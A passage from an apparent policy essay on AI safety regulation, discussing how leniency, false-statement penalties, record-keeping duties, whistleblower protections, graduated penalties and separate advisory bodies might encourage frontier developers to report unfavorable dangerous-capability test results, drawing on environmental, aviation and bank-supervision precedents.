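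Leniency seems to work best when firms think they might be caught anyway. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied an EPA program that reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed. The study can't show how many violations they did not report. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies reported under the program were typically minor and often involved paperwork.

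For an AI developer, the main penalty for bad news may be the veto itself, and a reviewer can't waive the veto without allowing a dangerous model to be released. An amnesty therefore suits past failures better than a model awaiting approval. The reviewer could waive fines for a developer that admits it tested last year's model poorly, and still require better tests before the next release. It could also promise never to punish developers for unfavorable results they report promptly, while keeping the power to act on the danger. Even then, a developer with a dangerous model might prefer to say nothing.

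### False statements and missing records

Legislators can also penalize silence and deception. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

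The word "misleading" matters because Boeing's description of the 737 MAX software and the biology example's report that a model "scored below the expert baseline" were both technically accurate. A prosecutor could argue that the biology report misled readers by leaving out that the score was still rising, but would struggle to win if the author sincerely thought the improvement was about to stop. The largest fine is also only $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company big enough to count as a large developer.

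A duty to keep records gives investigators something to compare with the developer's statements. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep the records for five years after they stopped offering the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that would bring it much closer to California's SB 53, which has no such general duty. SB 53 does require developers to keep for five years whatever they remove from the documents they must publish. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while the New York law allows 72 hours. In the yearly audit under Illinois's SB 315, an outsider can ask for the records behind a developer's claims.

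Records are most reliable when computers create them automatically, because staff then can't leave out a result they think isn't worth writing down. Opinions are harder to capture, but a reviewer could require every tester to answer the same question after every test, such as how high the score would probably go with another week of work. The engineer in the biology example would then have to write the hunch down or give a false answer. Since everyone would have to answer, writing "it will probably pass 65" would look less like an accusation. Some testers would surely learn to give bland answers, but the reviewer could later compare their predictions with the results of further tests.

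Whistleblower laws protect people who disclose what their employer won't. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must give anyone who reports one monthly updates on the company's response.

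An engineer who saw a manager delete alarming test results would have a fairly strong case for protection. One who only suspected that a score of 64 would rise to 66 might not, because the suspicion involves neither a specific danger nor a clear violation. A broader law could protect any honest report to the reviewer about safety testing. This might lead to more mistaken reports and disputes with unhappy employees, and the company might respond by showing sensitive results to fewer people. Meta employees said the company tightened its rules for sensitive research soon after Frances Haugen's leak.

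Personal responsibility puts similar pressure on managers. American regulators have had the power to remove bank officials for serious misconduct since 1966, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally. But executives whose companies admitted weak controls before correcting their accounts were more likely to lose their jobs than those whose companies had said nothing. A law that punished AI managers whenever a danger came to light could penalize candor in the same way. Punishing them only for what they knew would give them a reason to avoid learning about dangers. A better law would require a named manager to certify that staff had looked for unfavorable results and that the company had passed them on, and would punish a false certificate even if the model turned out to be safe.

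### Smaller penalties before a halt

For a long time, bank supervisors had a power that was often too severe to use. After 1863, the OCC could close a national bank that broke the law, but closing it would cut off credit to local businesses. Tarullo explains that the agency often overlooked violations, and that it had no legal remedy against a bank that ignored its advice unless the bank had also broken a statutory rule. The FDIC likewise began with little more than the power to end a bank's insurance. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and broader powers to fine in 1978. Examiners can now also issue written findings and lower a bank's rating, and a bank that wants approval for a merger has a strong reason to fix its problems quickly.

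An AI reviewer with a similar range of powers could require more tests, limit a model to certain customers, switch off a dangerous feature or order a repair by a set date. It would stop the model only if these measures weren't enough. The worked example from the second section shows how much this could help. There, a developer whose model fails a test keeps 10 if the reviewer ends the project and 70 if it can repair and release the model. If the reviewer ends a share p of the projects that fail and orders repairs for the rest, a failed test leaves the developer with 70 − 60p on average. An optional test is worth running if this average is above 60, so p must be below one in six. If the law bars untested models and the developer can choose how strong a test to run, the developer prefers a strong test if the average is above 50, so p must be below one in three.

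These numbers are made up, but they show that a reviewer can keep the power to stop a model without discouraging tests if developers expect that power to be used rarely. Developers have to believe this before they test, so the reviewer would need published criteria and a record of following them. Anthropic received neither criteria nor a realistic deadline in June 2026.

Milder penalties also make it easier for officials to put off a hard decision. The Federal Reserve had plenty of intermediate powers over SVB and was slow to use them. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress tried to limit such delays by requiring regulators to take certain steps as a bank's capital fell. The rule was little help with SVB, because the bank's official capital ratios looked healthy. An AI law could require the reviewer to tighten restrictions as test scores rose, but this would give developers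 another reason to keep their scores low. Tying restrictions to missed deadlines might be safer. If a developer hadn't fixed a known fault by the agreed date, restrictions would follow automatically unless the reviewer publicly explained why they shouldn't. This would sometimes punish a developer for an unexpectedly difficult repair.

### Separating advice from the decision

Bank examiners give a bank advice and also recommend penalties against it, so a bank that asks for help may be giving evidence against itself. The aviation system avoids this by having NASA receive safety reports while the FAA keeps the power to punish. An AI law could similarly set up one body to help developers find and fix dangers and another to decide whether they can release the model.

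In the biology example, the engineer could tell the advisers about the hunch without affecting the decision directly. The advisers might suggest another week of tests and, if the score passed 65, help the company design safeguards. The deciding body would then run its own tests on the finished model. This resembles the private testing in the worked example, where the public got a safer model but the reviewer never learned about the earlier danger.

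Separating the advisers from the deciding body would achieve little if the advisers told it everything they heard. Developers would be as careful with the advisers as with the deciding body, just as they might be with the auditors under the FRONTIER Act. The law would have to forbid the advisers from sharing what they learned, at least without the developer's consent. The deciding body would then know less and would need strong testers of its own to compensate. The government would have to pay for two groups of scarce experts, and developers would have to give both groups access.

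The hardest case is a developer that ignores its advisers. Suppose the advisers learn that a model can help novices make a biological weapon, and the developer applies for approval without mentioning it. If the advisers stay silent, the government will have known about the danger and allowed the release. If the law lets them disclose it, developers will know that the promise of confidentiality doesn't cover the most serious cases. Aviation makes a similar exception for accidents and crimes, and pilots still file reports. But a pilot's ordinary mistake rarely comes close to that exception, while some of the findings an AI developer most needs help with would clearly fall under it.

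A narrow exception for severe and imminent harm would probably still be worth having. The advisers could first give the company a short, fixed period to report the danger, and tell the deciding body only if the company didn't. Developers could no longer hear about such a danger and do nothing, and some would stop asking for advice about their most dangerous models. The deciding body would have to find the dangers in those models through its own tests.
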